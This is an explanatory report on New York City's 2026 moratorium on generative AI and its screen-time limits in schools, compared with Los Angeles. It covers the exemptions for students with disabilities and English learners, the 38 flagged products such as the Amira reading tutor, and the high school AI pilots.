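The Los Angeles school board adopted maximum screen times for every grade on 23 June 2026, and through eighth grade they include homework. Dale and Yu (2026) list the final figures. For comparison, New York's daily recommendations are multiplied here by five school days:

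| Grades | New York, minutes a week | Los Angeles, minutes a week |
|---|---|---|
| Preschool to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 | 150, recommended | 100 |
| 4 to 5 | 150, recommended | 150 |
| 6 to 8 | 225, recommended | 360, with 60 per subject |
| 9 to 12 | No figure | 600, with 90 per subject |

K-12 Dive (2026) gave higher limits for Los Angeles, with 60 minutes a day for grades 2 to 5 and 120 for older students. The school board lowered several limits through an amendment by board member Nick Melvoin, which probably explains the difference.

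New York's limits are stricter than Los Angeles's in second grade and, on paper, in middle school. Los Angeles is stricter in third grade, and only Los Angeles sets a numerical limit for high school. Both allow fourth- and fifth-graders 150 minutes, but Los Angeles counts homework toward the limit. The Los Angeles rules also block YouTube and, through eighth grade, largely prohibit devices at lunch and recess. They make exceptions for district and state tests, students with disabilities, and subjects that depend on computers, such as graphic design.

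Los Angeles is phasing in its limits, starting with the youngest students in August 2026, followed by grades 2 to 5 in November and everyone else in January 2027. Software on school-issued devices records screen time, which together with content blocking costs about $1 million a year. The software does not shut a device off when the time runs out, according to LAist's *The school year begins in LA with one big change*, so a Los Angeles maximum may feel to teachers much like a New York recommendation. But the district will review the data at the end of the year and, unlike New York, will be able to find out how often schools exceeded the maximum.

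Los Angeles also faced a problem that New York's policy leaves schools to solve. A middle school student has five or six teachers, and Melvoin argued that they would find it much harder to coordinate a single daily total, so the board set limits by subject. New York recommends one daily total of 45 minutes. If three teachers each assign 20 minutes on a laptop, the student reaches 60.

Schools will also find it hard to fit in software they already use. Los Angeles had recommended about 90 minutes a week on i-Ready, a program for math and reading practice, according to Scientific American. That would now use up nearly all of a third-grader's weekly allowance. Some lessons have no cheap substitute. Armaghan Khan, a middle school science teacher in Los Angeles, told LAist that about three-quarters of his class's work was on screens, including a car-crash simulator that teaches Newton's laws.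 His school has a lab but no budget for it. In New York, the simulator would not count toward the limit if the department had approved it centrally.

Rocío Rivas, the board's vice president, warned before the vote that schools might end up "counting minutes" and auditing classrooms instead of looking at what students learn. Erin Mote, who runs the education nonprofit InnovateEDU, made a similar objection to New York's policy, telling K-12 Dive that the discussion should be about "screen value". Schools Beyond Screens, the parent group that campaigned for the Los Angeles limits, considers that phrase a technology industry talking point.

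Federal officials are split too. Klein reports that Kirsten Baesler, an assistant secretary of education, urged schools to consider educational value as well as time, while the Surgeon General's office recommended in May that schools limit screen time. The evidence favors Mote and Baesler, since the type of use matters more in studies than an extra half hour or one less. But minutes are easier for teachers to measure, because judging educational value takes training and time that many schools do not have.

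### Whether the recommendations change anything

Kelly Clancy of Parents for AI Caution objected that New York's version was too weak. In a statement Klein quoted, she said that children past second grade would face "only easily ignored recommendations" and that the policy did not significantly change conditions in the schools.

Clancy is right about the text. Samuels more or less confirmed it on the first day of school, when he told reporters that he did not expect strict enforcement in grades 3 to 8. He did not want anyone telling schools "you're at 31 minutes", according to Chalkbeat's *NYC back to school* (2026). He was not answering Clancy directly, but his remark addresses her point. The "spirit" of the policy is to move students away from screens where possible, and timing their use to the minute would miss that aim. Principals and superintendents are to monitor how the policy works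 from day to day.

That defence would be stronger if the city could tell whether the spirit was catching on. Neither the press release nor the guidance gives a figure for students' device use before September or a way to measure it now. If a typical fourth-grader used to spend 20 minutes a day on a laptop, following the recommendation would change nothing, but if it was 90 minutes, even partial compliance would be a big change. Clancy's second claim, that little will change in practice, could therefore be true, but it is a prediction.

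Advice from a school can still have some influence. Several parents whom Chalkbeat interviewed that morning planned to use the policy to start conversations with their children about screens. Bora Lee, whose younger child is a fourth-grader at P.S. 107 in Brooklyn, said her children are more likely to stick to 30 minutes when she can tell them the limit comes from the school. Julia Jackson, who has two sets of twins in fourth and fifth grade, was glad to have a rule to point to. These parents already wanted less screen time, and first-day interviews cannot show how much time classes spent on laptops later in the year.

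Nickel Douglas, whose daughter is in fourth grade at P.S. 235, was disappointed. The school had given the girl a laptop, which was easier to carry than a stack of books, and Douglas thinks she learns more on it. The written limits don't stop a school from lending a fourth-grader a laptop to take home, but a cautious principal might go further than recommended and end the practice.

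## Exemptions for students with disabilities and English learners

New York City Public Schools exempts technology that a student receives through an IEP or a 504 plan, the two legally binding documents that set out a disabled student's support. The exemption covers both the AI ban and the screen limits, in every grade. Without it, a first-grader who cannot speak could lose the tablet she uses to communicate. The department also promises students with disabilities and English learners continued access to "other necessary tools", a much vaguer commitment.

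Neither the guidance nor the press release gives the number of students in these groups. In recent years the city has had very roughly 200,000 students with IEPs and 150,000 English learners, with some children in both groups. If the younger grades have a proportional share, about 130,000 students with IEPs and 100,000 English learners are among the nearly 600,000 children under the moratorium. Far fewer will need an exempt device, since many IEPs provide support such as speech therapy or a smaller class. The city's announcement doesn't give the number of 504 plans, or the number of IEPs and 504 plans that include technology.

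### How a student gets assistive technology

The federal Individuals with Disabilities Education Act requires schools to write an Individualized Education Program (IEP) for a child whose disability calls for special education. The IEP sets out the child's goals and services, and the school must review it at least once a year. A boy with dyslexia who needs specialized reading lessons would probably have one. A 504 plan is for a child who can follow ordinary lessons with some adjustment. It is named after Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, which bars disability discrimination by anyone who receives federal money. A girl who learns like her classmates but can't grip a pencil might only need a 504 plan that lets her type.

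The IEP team includes the child's parents, teachers, a district representative and someone who can interpret test results. Federal law requires the team to consider whether the child needs assistive technology, which the law defines as almost any item that helps a child with a disability do more. Both a rubber pencil grip and a computer qualify. The team would normally start from a task the child can't manage, such as getting a paragraph onto paper, and a specialist may try out several tools with the child. If the child needs one of them, the team writes it into the plan and the school supplies it for free. A 504 team, made up of people who know the child, makes a similar judgement.

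Under the new policy, the teams still make these decisions. They also decide how much screen time goes with the technology, so the city's 30- and 45-minute limits do not apply.

### What the law requires

Mamdani said at the press conference that some of the exemptions were there "to adhere to state law", according to the NYC Mayor's Office transcript. State rules do require assistive technology for students who need it, but the main obligation is federal. The disabilities act entitles every eligible child to a "free appropriate public education". Schools must therefore provide any device a child needs to get that education, and city policy cannot override this requirement. If the city took the device away, a parent could seek an impartial hearing, where the moratorium would not be a valid defence. The department acknowledges that it must provide technology in these plans "regardless of our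 AI or screen time policies".

The city keeps some choice over the product. In *Board of Education v. Rowley* (1982), a case about a deaf girl, the Supreme Court held that schools don't have to provide the best possible education. A later ruling raised the standard, but parents still can't insist on a particular brand when another would serve the child as well. If an IEP only calls for software that reads text aloud, a school could replace a program that uses generative AI with an older one, as long as the older one works for that child.

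The law gives English learners a weaker claim to any particular tool than it gives students with disabilities. In *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), a suit by Chinese-speaking students in San Francisco, the Supreme Court held that schools must do something to help children who can't understand the lessons. New York State requires bilingual classes or special instruction in English. A school can meet these duties with a bilingual teacher and no translation app. The city therefore had more choice over the language exemption than over disability plans, and it could narrow that exemption much more easily next year.

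### Eye-tracking software

Ailish Brady, the mayor's education adviser, gave one example for each group when a reporter asked. Her example for students with disabilities was eye-tracking software, which uses a camera to follow a student's eyes so that the student can type by looking at letters. Brady said students "write whole papers" this way. She mentioned ALS, a disease that gradually destroys muscle control, and severe cerebral palsy, which affects movement from early childhood. ALS is very rare in children, so cerebral palsy is more likely in a classroom.

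Brady said these students would be exempt from the screen limits and would have "all the time they need". A student typing by eye at a plausible ten words a minute would need half an hour to write a 300-word essay, which is a fifth-grader's whole recommended allowance for the day. Brady referred only to the 30- and 45-minute caps, but the exemption matters most through second grade, where the limit is an actual prohibition.

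Eye tracking hardly needs an exemption from the AI ban, because it uses pattern recognition to work out where a child is looking, and the ban covers only software that creates content. But programs for typing by eye often suggest the next word, and Victor Lee of Stanford told Klein that some predictive text now comes from generative models. A student whose program uses such a model needs the AI exemption too, and the written guidance allows it if the program is part of the plan.

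It is harder to decide how much the software should write. When it completes a word, it saves effort and the essay is still the student's own. Suggesting a whole sentence saves far more effort, which helps a child who types with her eyes, but it also replaces some of the thinking that officials want students to do themselves. The city leaves this decision to the child's team, which is probably right because the answer depends on the child.

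### The Hello app

Brady's example for English learners was the Hello app, which translates between teachers and their students or parents. The department created the app, which has passed the department's ERMA privacy review. Brady called the app an exemption but did not say from which limit.

Letting a student use a translation app is most likely an exemption from the AI ban. The app produces new text at a user's request, so it fits the department's definition of generative AI fairly well, whatever technology it runs on. A teacher who uses the app to talk to a parent needs no exemption, because no student is operating it.

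The screen limits are less clear for English learners. The department explicitly exempts "associated screen time" only for technology in an IEP or 504 plan, and being an English learner does not entitle a child to either. But it also promises that devices a student needs to "communicate with peers and teachers" will remain available. A first-grader who has just arrived from Ecuador can presumably use the app on a tablet, even though the rest of the class may not have tablets.

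Samuels added that assistive technology that helps students communicate with their parents would be allowed as well.

Permission to use the app doesn't mean its translations are good enough. *Can Schools Trust AI to Translate for Non-English-Speaking Parents?* (Klein, 2026) describes problems with privacy and accuracy. News 12 reported that the March guidance did not let staff use an AI translation as the final draft of a critical communication, and Samuels said the guidance still applies to teachers. A live conversation has no draft to check. The app seems fine for telling a mother that her son forgot his coat, but a school should use a human interpreter to explain his IEP to her.

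### Who approves "other necessary tools"

Plenty of useful technology is not in any plan. The department acknowledges that some tools provide "important support outside of mandates" and gives one example, technologies that support communication. It does not say who decides whether a tool is necessary.

A reporter asked Brady whether a tool had to be written into a student's IEP or whether teachers could use some discretion. Brady replied that it could also be in a 504 plan. If teachers thought other assistive technology would help a student with a disability, she said, "they can discuss that with the IEP coordinator at their school".

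Brady did not clearly answer yes or no, or explain whether the coordinator can approve the tool or whether the student may use it in the meantime. A cautious teacher would wait for approval, and the safest form of approval is an entry in the student's plan. Adding one need not take months, because federal law lets parents and the district agree in writing to amend an IEP without a meeting of the whole team. Brady's answer does not help English learners without disabilities, because they have no IEP for a coordinator to manage.

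The official texts also differ on whether exemptions require an application, and a principal could defend either reading. According to the NYC Mayor's Office press release, exceptions "will be granted", which suggests that someone applies and someone else decides. Under the department's guidance, exempt students "continue to have access", which suggests that they can keep using their current tools without applying.

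In any case, the tool must have passed ERMA, so a teacher can't put a free translation app on a student's tablet just because the child needs it.

Parents who disagree with a school's decision can request a hearing if their child has an IEP. BetaNYC, whose executive director has a Deaf four-year-old, points out that the policy itself came with no published complaint path or appeal process. The department refers families with concerns to the school, its leadership team or the local Community Education Council. Those may be the only options when the dispute is over a translation tool that no plan covers.

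### Tools that serve a whole class

Klein reports that some translation apps and text-to-speech programs now use generative AI. Schools often give such programs to all students, but the city's exemption for disability plans applies to individual students.

Suppose a fourth-grade class of 25 has a reading program that uses generative AI to read any page aloud and translate it. Two students have IEPs that call for read-aloud software, and four others are learning English. The two with IEPs keep the program or get another that works for them. The four English learners have a good claim to the translations as a necessary tool, though no one has to document that. The other 19 are not allowed to use these features, and one of them could be a struggling reader with undiagnosed dyslexia.

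The school would then have to turn the features off for 19 accounts and leave them on for six, if the software allows that. Turning them off for everyone is simpler, but the school would still have to provide a replacement for the two students with IEPs. The English learners would have only the city's promise to rely on. Selective access also singles students out, since classmates can see who is wearing the headphones.

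It is debatable whether reading aloud should count as generative AI. A synthetic voice creates new audio, which the department's definition includes, but the words are the author's. Older read-aloud software gives the child much the same result with different technology. Lee predicted "weird, unexpected edge cases" of this kind, where a tool has generative parts but isn't what the policy was meant to cover.

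A software update may also bring a tool that a school already uses under the ban. *NYC students face AI ban in new school year* (Gould, 2026) reports that Samuels acknowledged in a radio interview that companies add AI to existing products this way. After such an update, a read-aloud program in a student's IEP would still be allowed, but one that a teacher had simply found useful might be banned.

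### Advocates' reactions and the cases so far

State lawmakers praised the exemptions at the announcement. Robert Carroll, who chairs the State Assembly's committee on libraries and education technology, called the exemption for students with disabilities "essential". Assembly Member Jo Anne Simon, who used to teach deaf students and chaired a dyslexia society, welcomed the attention to assistive technology for students with disabilities and English learners. Her experience gives her opinion some weight, but she also attended as a supporter of the policy.

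Organisations that represent disabled or immigrant students seem to have been much quieter than the parents who campaigned for the ban. In June, WXXI News had already asked in *Some students with disabilities rely on screens at school* (2026) what would happen to those students under screen bans. After the New York and Los Angeles announcements, Axios reported that some educators feared sweeping bans could take away useful tools, for example from students with special needs and English learners.

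Levine (2025), policy director of Advocates for Children of New York, told the City Council in January 2025 that her group heard every day from "parent after parent" struggling to get disabled children the education they need. Her complaint predates the policy by 19 months, but it may matter more than newer ones because the firmest exemption requires a plan, and a child still waiting for an evaluation doesn't have one.

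No individual case of a student losing or keeping a device under the policy appears to have drawn public attention since September, but there is a dispute over one product. The department put Wordly, a translation tool for English learners, on its list of 38 programs that violate the policy, according to 商傳媒's *紐約市禁逾38款學生用AI工具 部分廠商質疑產品誤上黑榜* (2026), a Taiwanese news summary. The company denies that Wordly uses generative AI. Even if it does, the city's promise to English learners ought to protect it, so the listing is hard to explain either way. The department told Chalkbeat's *NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools* (2026) that its restrictions apply to generative features for students, not necessarily to whole products. That distinction doesn't help much here, because translation is the reason to use Wordly. 商傳媒 does not report whether any school has stopped using it.

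The list also includes Arriba la Lectura, a Spanish-language reading program from Houghton Mifflin Harcourt. The publisher says its products have no AI for students. If that is true, there should be no features to switch off, and Spanish-speaking children would not lose anything.

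## The 38 flagged products, with the reading tutor Amira as the main example

At the September press conference, Mamdani promised to "fully discontinue or disable the AI components" of more than 38 programs that schools had been allowed to use, but he didn't name any of them. Later in the session he put the number at "more than 30" and then "close to 40", according to the NYC Mayor's Office transcript. The list Chalkbeat later obtained has 38 entries, so "more than 38" was slightly too high.

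Mamdani's accounts of what would happen to the programs are harder to reconcile. A program with its AI components disabled still works, minus a feature. But Mamdani also said that the city was "discontinuing the use" of close to 40 products with AI "at the heart" of them, which would mean that schools lost the products altogether. Brady gave a version between the two, in which the AI would be switched off where possible and the product dropped where not, and the department went on to do roughly that.

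A reporter pointed out that earlier in the summer the city had no list of the AI products in its schools, and asked whether it had one now. Mamdani replied that officials had "cataloged" the products to be discontinued and that the details "will be sent out". Chalkbeat spent more than a month asking for the list before publishing it on 23 October, six weeks into the school year. Campaigners had met the same secrecy in the spring, when NYC Public School Parents (2026), a blog that Leonie Haimson runs, complained that the department would not name the AI products in its schools because it had signed non-disclosure agreements with the vendors.

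The 38 products come from existing citywide contracts, according to Chalkbeat's *What to know about NYC public schools generative AI ban* (2026). They are not a full inventory of AI in the city's classrooms, because principals can also make smaller purchases directly from vendors, and a school could own a program with a chatbot that isn't on the list. Officials admitted that they had little hard data on how much AI the 1,600 schools were using, and they declined to release the results of a survey on the subject. The day before classes began, Gould reported that Samuels had told the radio station WNYC that schools might have AI tools beyond the 38.

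### What the list contains

The list includes widely used reading and math curriculums, tools for assessing students, and a chatbot the department developed. Chalkbeat contacted the companies behind all 38 products. Several said they did not use the kind of AI the policy prohibits and did not know why the department had flagged them. A few had already turned off their AI features and received permission to continue.

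Seven products that 商傳媒 picked out in its summary show how differently the flagged programs fared:

| Product | What it is | Response | Position in late October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | Reading tutor | Company asked the department for clarity | Barred outright |
| Teaching Assistant | Chatbot the department built with Microsoft | None needed | Disabled |
| Magma Math | Math platform with AI-written hints | Company turned the AI off | Cleared on 5 October |
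| All In Learning | Student assessment tools | Company turned off AI scoring | Cleared |
| Read 180 | Reading program from HMH | Publisher denies student-facing AI | Flagged, disputed |
| Arriba la Lectura | Spanish reading program from HMH | Publisher denies student-facing AI | Flagged, disputed |
| Wordly | Translation tool | Company denies using generative AI | Flagged, disputed |

Of these seven, two are out of use, two are back in classrooms without their AI, and two companies dispute the other three. These proportions are not a reliable guide to all 38, because the seven come from a news summary, which naturally favors newsworthy cases.

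Magma Math's case went as the city intended. The platform gave students AI-written hints, which the company could remove while leaving the math problems in place. It did so, and the department cleared the product on 5 October, almost four weeks after classes began. A teacher who had planned the fall around Magma had to wait or find something else. Henrik Appert, the company's chief executive, said it had also released a paper version of its problems.

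All In Learning turned off its AI scoring right after the announcement and remained in more than a hundred city schools. Its listing is odd because teachers usually do the scoring, and it isn't obvious that students operate the feature or that it creates any content. The department has prohibited AI grading since March under its separate rules for staff, so the feature had to go anyway. The listing suggests that reviewers looked for AI that broke any of the department's rules, not only for generative AI used by children. If so, some of the companies that say they have no banned AI may be using a narrower definition than the reviewers did.

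A flag did not always mean a ban. The department told Chalkbeat that it was still working with companies to find out whether they could disable the AI features. In late October, the list could therefore include products whose AI had been removed, products that were being dropped because they kept their AI, and products whose status was undecided.

### How Amira works

Amira is a tutor for children who are learning to read. The child wears a headset and reads a story aloud from the screen while the program listens. Suppose the sentence is "The horse ran through the gate" and a third-grader reads "house" instead of "horse". A listening tutor handles that in roughly five steps:

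1. The program records the child's voice, cuts the recording into very short slices and estimates which speech sound each slice contains.
2. It lines the sounds up with the printed sentence. Because it knows which words the child is meant to say, this is a much easier job than taking dictation.
3. It marks each word as correct, wrong or skipped. Here, "horse" is wrong.
4. It chooses a form of help, such as pronouncing the word, splitting it into sounds or asking the child to try again.
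5. It adds the result to a record that shows the teacher how fast the child reads and which mistakes keep coming back.

None of this requires generative AI. Matching sounds to words is a way of finding patterns, which New York City Public Schools counts as AI but not as generative AI. The help can come from prompts that people wrote and recorded in advance. In the 1990s, decades before ChatGPT, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University were building tutors that listened to children read, and Amira grew out of their work.

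A tutor generates content when it composes something new, such as a response to a child's answer about why the fox in the story lied, or a story built around the words a particular child finds difficult. A company could in principle remove functions like these and keep the listening function.

Even speech recognition is less clear-cut than it used to be. Some newer systems work much like a chatbot, predicting the transcript piece by piece from the sound and the words so far. If a child misreads "The horse ran through the gate" as "The house ran through the gate", such a system might still write "horse" because that word is more likely in the sentence. That would be a serious flaw in a reading tutor, so its designers have good reason to limit it. But a school official who tries out the program can't tell which type of model it uses.

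How much of Amira would still work depends on what "turning off the AI" means. If only the generative functions were turned off, Amira could still detect a child's reading mistakes and help the child fix them. With all of its AI off, it would only display a story, and the teacher would get no record of the child's errors. A paper book would do the same job without using any of the 30 minutes of screen time recommended for a third-grader.

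### What happened to Amira in New York

When asked about Amira on 2 September, Brady chose the milder outcome and said that its AI would be turned off. The company told Chalkbeat that 222 city schools, about one in seven, were using the product, and that it had contacted the department to find out what the policy meant for it.

City Council member Lincoln Restler had spoken at the announcement as if the matter were closed. He said dozens of parents had complained to him the previous year about children "talking into AI programs" in reading lessons. According to him, the teachers and the principal had not wanted the software either, and "a small faction" within the department was pushing it. He said "that all changes" on the first day of school. He did not name a product, but his description closely fits Amira.

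Restler turned out to be right. 商傳媒 reports that the department barred Amira completely because officials concluded that its core functions could not run without AI. 商傳媒 compiled its report from the foreign press and does not cite a department document, so its wording of the reason is second-hand. The outcome is still believable because it follows from the fallback Brady described. 商傳媒 gives no date for the decision, so some of the 222 schools may have kept using the tutor in September.

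The reported reason fits poorly with the written policy, which restricts only generative AI. If officials could not separate Amira from a generative feature used in every lesson, the policy supports the ban. If the feature was speech recognition, officials applied a stricter test than the one they had published. The answer would also affect other software that uses speech recognition, such as tools for dictating essays or practising French pronunciation.

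Banning Amira makes little practical difference for the youngest children. The separate limits on devices keep individual tablets out of class through second grade, so a six-year-old could not have practised with Amira at school even without the AI ban. The device rules might have allowed it only for testing, because they exempt screeners for reading problems.

New Mexico uses Amira's screener. The state turned to Amira in 2025, according to *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?*, an October opinion piece by Casap, who used to promote Google's products to schools. A court had ordered New Mexico in 2018 to do better by its most underserved students, and officials hoped the software would help more of them read well. On 15 July 2026, a state education official and Mark Angel, Amira's chief executive, defended it before lawmakers. Casap likens the backlash against classroom AI to refusing measles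 vaccines. The comparison is unfair to parents, since no reading program has anything close to the evidence behind the measles vaccine. He makes a narrower and better point that a district that removes a screener needs another way to find the children who can't read.

Parents in New York had complained about consent as well as teaching. NYC Public School Parents (2025) objected that schools used Amira widely without parental input. State guidance calls for that input before a school allows the collection of biometric data, which can include recordings of a child's voice.

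Baltimore County, Maryland, is also giving up Amira. Its schools are phasing the tutor out while parents there call for less screen time, Griffith (2026) reported on 13 November in *Baltimore County schools phase out AI reading bot*. Amira had a good reputation in the county and had once been credited with higher test scores.

### HMH and the AI it says it does not have

The reporter who asked about Amira also asked about HMH (Houghton Mifflin Harcourt), which publishes the most popular of the city's three mandated reading programs. Brady replied that the AI in "any HMH products" the reporter had mentioned would be turned off too. An HMH spokesperson then told Chalkbeat that "there is no student-facing AI in Into Reading", the company's elementary school curriculum.

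If the company is right, Brady promised to switch off something that never existed. The department nevertheless put several HMH products on its list. 商傳媒 names Read 180, for students who have fallen behind in reading, and Arriba la Lectura, the Spanish counterpart of Into Reading. It does not mention Into Reading.

Both sides could be acting in good faith. HMH may offer AI tools for teachers on the same platform that students use, and a reviewer may have flagged the whole platform. This is a guess, because the department has not published the evidence behind individual entries. A school that relies on Arriba la Lectura has only the publisher's statement to weigh against the list.

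According to 商傳媒, Haimson warned against trusting companies' own statements about their AI and called for a fuller, more open review in which the department evaluates the products independently. That seems right, and it would protect companies as well as children. Someone could easily settle part of the dispute with HMH by logging in with a student account and looking for any place where a child can ask the software a question and get a newly written answer. This would not catch every generative feature, since a model can also write hints or quiz questions without the student knowing, but it would catch the kind that parents worry about most.

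### Gemini on school Chromebooks

Unlike Amira, Google's chatbot Gemini reached students without a teacher having to choose it. It came loaded on many of the Chromebooks that schools hand out, and Axios notes that it can also appear when students search the web on them. In late April, Haimson (2026) complained in public comments on school contracts that Gemini was one of many AI products "pushed on schools in the last few weeks" and that it prompted children to ask for its help with writing or drawing. A few weeks earlier, according to NYC Public School Parents, the department had added Gemini to TeachHub, its website for teachers, and begun encouraging them to use it.

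The reporter's question to Brady on 2 September included Gemini, but Brady's answer addressed Amira and HMH and not Google. Advocates reported a private assurance that the department would shut Gemini off, which is consistent with the rule but weaker than a public commitment. 商傳媒 does not name Gemini among the flagged products, and no official appears to have publicly confirmed that the department has shut it off.

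Shutting Gemini off should be technically simple. Google gives school systems an administrator's control panel for turning services on or off for groups of accounts, so a district can in principle block the chatbot for a fifth-grader and leave it on for the teacher. The block would apply only to the school account, so a child could still use Gemini at home with a parent's account. Education Week likewise described the city's plan as turning AI components off on school-issued devices.

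Google plans to make the product's Guided Learning feature the default on school devices, according to Chalkbeat's *AI in Education*. The company says the feature will make students do more of the thinking themselves.

 

New York's rule makes no exception for such improvements. Through eighth grade, the moratorium bars chatbots that generate text, whether they ask a child leading questions or write the whole essay.

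### The chatbot the department built

The most awkward entry on the list is the department's own AI teaching assistant. In 2023, a month after it dropped its block on ChatGPT, the department confirmed to the City Council that it would work with Microsoft on the assistant and wanted to be a "global leader" in classroom AI. *NYC schools to introduce AI-powered teaching assistant into classrooms*, from the conservative outlet The Blaze, states those facts clearly, though it is hostile to the project and mostly relays a New York Post story.

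The resulting chatbot, Teaching Assistant, was running in six schools last year, and the department has now disabled it, 商傳媒 reports. Six schools out of 1,600 is a tiny trial for a three-year-old project, so few students will have noticed that the chatbot is gone.

The department's own chatbot is the easiest case to classify because it generates text to answer students' questions, and no useful program would remain without that function. It also has no obvious future in high schools this year, because it is not one of the five approved pilots. The department applied the rule to this tool, but its other in-house tool, the Hello translation app, keeps its exemption.

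### Why the AI is hard to separate

The policy allows predictive software but bans generative software, though the two work in much the same way. A language model gives every possible next word a probability. After "The dog chased the", it might give "cat" 40%, "ball" 20% and "piano" almost nothing. A phone keyboard shows the few most likely words and lets the writer choose. A chatbot picks one itself, adds it to the sentence and repeats the calculation, hundreds of times for an essay. Klein calls generative AI "arguably just a supercharged way" of doing what predictive text does.

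A keyboard that suggests words differs from a chatbot in how much the software writes and who chooses the words. The department's definition depends instead on whether the content is new and whether a user asked for it. Those criteria work well for an essay but badly for a suggested word.

Most classroom software also runs on the vendor's own servers, and the vendor decides which features each customer gets. If it switches off AI hints for New York, a teacher may see a button disappear, but she can't tell whether a person or a model wrote the remaining hints. Chalkbeat found it unclear how officials would decide that a company had removed enough of the AI, and a later update could restore it without notice. In the interview that Gould quotes, Samuels said vendors "absolutely must communicate" their updates to the department, which relies on the same companies whose statements Haimson does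 not trust. The new review of software purchases may help with products that schools have yet to buy, but a vendor can still add a chatbot months after its program passes.

Search engines pose a different problem because schools cannot do without them. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families, judged both Google's default AI summaries and its "AI mode" unacceptable for children because they gave wrong answers and missed signs that a child might be in danger. Even if a school hid the summaries, searches would still lead students to websites full of AI-written text, often unlabeled. A student who copies a paragraph from one of these sites avoids the same work as a student who asks a chatbot for it, but the moratorium probably does not cover the sites, because the child is only reading and the sites may not contain any generative software.

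Victor Lee, the Stanford professor, concluded that turning off generative AI for entire schools is very difficult and maybe impossible. "These things are just going to get harder and harder," he told Klein. Jean-Claude Brizard, who heads the education technology nonprofit Digital Promise, told K-12 Dive that he did not know how anyone could ban AI in tools, and that schools should train adults to guide students in using it.

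Kelly Clancy of Parents for AI Caution calls this kind of reasoning "a lazy argument". She thinks restrictions are worth trying even if AI is in everything, and that they can push companies to remove the worst features from their products.

The first weeks of the policy give her some support. Magma Math and All In Learning both had AI features in New York classrooms, and both quickly removed them when they risked losing a customer with hundreds of thousands of students. Neither is shown to have changed what it sells elsewhere, and a feature switched off for one city is easy to switch back on. Magma's paper math problems are a more lasting change, if they sell. The same pressure doesn't work on a company like Amira, which can't remove the AI because its product depends on it.

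Lee and Clancy disagree less than they seem to. Lee doubts that a ban can be complete, but he told Klein he understood why the two districts wanted to look harder at AI that students use. For Clancy, a ban only has to be strong enough to change what companies offer. Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown University professor who studies technology and families, shares some of Clancy's optimism. She thinks districts can turn off the most troubling features and hopes the moratoriums will lead to ideas for building safe products for schools. "Right now, we're just not even close," she said. But she would rather leave such decisions to individual schools or communities than have a system as large and varied as New York's make one rule for everybody.

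## What high school students may do with AI

The moratorium applies only through eighth grade, but Gould reported that AI would be off limits in most high school classrooms too. Apart from the exemptions for disability and language, high school students can encounter AI at school only in two short lessons about it that everyone takes, in a career programme, or in one of five pilots.

### The lessons everyone takes

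Every high school student must complete two 45-minute "AI literacy" modules a year. Both Samuels and the written guidance describe the course as required, although the NYC Mayor's Office promised in its press release only that students would "have access" to the modules. They cover what AI is, its biases and risks, and how it may affect careers. New York City Public Schools also lists data privacy and the appropriate uses of AI in school. That last topic may be the most useful to students, since the department has told them so little about homework. Officials have not explained whether students will try a chatbot during the lessons or only hear about one.

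The city wants students to think critically about AI "before they begin to rely on it", but some already rely on it. *NYC Releases Its First Ever Comprehensive AI Guidelines* (Kumar, Rawal and colleagues, 2026), an article in Stuyvesant High School's student newspaper, quotes Tahsina Rahman, a sophomore who mostly uses AI to study for tests. She still supports the new limits because she thinks AI weakens critical thinking.

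Two modules come to 90 minutes a year, or six hours over four years of high school if the city keeps the requirement. BetaNYC asks why the city doesn't teach this through Computer Science for All, a decade-old programme whose teachers already cover how algorithms work. The question is fair, though BetaNYC has a stake in the answer because it has been involved in that work since 2018. The likely reason is that not every student takes computer science, and the city can give all of them a short module.

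Students in a pilot or a career programme must also take a longer course on AI. The department has not published its length.

### Career programmes

High schools may use AI in Career and Technical Education (courses that train students for a trade or profession), FutureReadyNYC (a city programme that links schoolwork to careers) and other courses that lead to a certificate. The department justifies this by saying that some jobs now require these tools. For example, a student in a web design course could use an AI coding assistant to repair a broken page under a teacher's supervision, but could not use it for a history essay.

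The career-course route is the least restricted of the three, although critics have paid far more attention to the pilots. The guidance sets no weekly time limit for these courses, no maximum number of students and no list of approved tools. It also extends the permission to "other career-connected learning", which a willing principal could interpret broadly. A student who codes with an AI assistant every day would use AI much more than one who spends 15 minutes a week in a pilot.

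### The five pilots

In an English class that uses Quill, students read a text, make a claim about it and support the claim with evidence. The AI comments on their writing, and they revise it. Quill never writes answers for students, according to its own announcement, *Quill.org Selected for New York City Public Schools AI Pilot* (2026). Quill's activities cover literature, history and science, including case studies about AI itself. Quill is a nonprofit, and its software is free to all American schools.

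Edia does something similar for math. According to VentureBeat's *AI startup Edia guarantees better math outcomes for school districts*, students type their working on a laptop, and the AI comments on it and offers step-by-step guidance when they get stuck. If a student solving 3x + 5 = 20 writes 3x = 25 on the next line, a good coach would ask what happened to the 5 instead of supplying the 15. State Senator Jabari Brisport, a former math teacher, watched a demonstration of the math pilot and was reminded of Photomath, an older phone app that turned a photo of a problem into a full written solution. Edia's approach is better in theory, but a program that keeps offering the next step will eventually solve the whole problem for the student.

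Edia's *The All-In-One AI Math Supplement* advertises gains of 8 to 23% in math scores. Mamdani dismissed research on younger students when the companies selling the products had paid for it, and by the same standard this figure should count for little. Teachers at the city's Franklin Delano Roosevelt High School began using Edia's AI coach in 2024, according to eSchool News (2025).

Brisk Teaching's Boost feature turns a text or video chosen by the teacher into an activity with a goal the teacher sets. Students open it from a link without creating an account, and the teacher follows their progress on a dashboard, according to Brisk Teaching's *Brisk Boost*. The AI may quiz them, debate them or comment on their writing.

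Playlab, the other nonprofit, offers a kit for building small AI apps. In the city's version, students use an app made for a particular assignment and then examine its output for bias and bad reasoning. Playlab also lets students build their own apps. It has a setting that makes the AI guide students toward an answer instead of giving it, but someone has to turn it on. Educators in one group of New York City schools built a collection of apps with Playlab before the pilots.

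In the Intel AI-Ready Schools pilot, students spend a semester identifying a problem in their community and developing an AI solution to it. For example, a group might try to train a program to spot potholes in photographs. This pilot is the least like a tutor because students mainly make the AI themselves.

### Two versions of the time limits

The press release came out on the morning of 2 September and the guidance went online that evening. They do not quite match:

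| Pilot | Press release | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Quill | No more than 15 minutes a week | 15 minutes a week, in one activity of 10 to 15 minutes |
| Edia | No more than 20 minutes a week | 20 minutes a week, in class and never as homework |
| Brisk Teaching | 10 to 20 minutes, once or twice a week | 20 to 40 minutes a week, in sessions of 10 to 15 minutes, once or twice a week |
| Playlab | No more than two assignments per marking period | 45 minutes a week, with two assignments per term |
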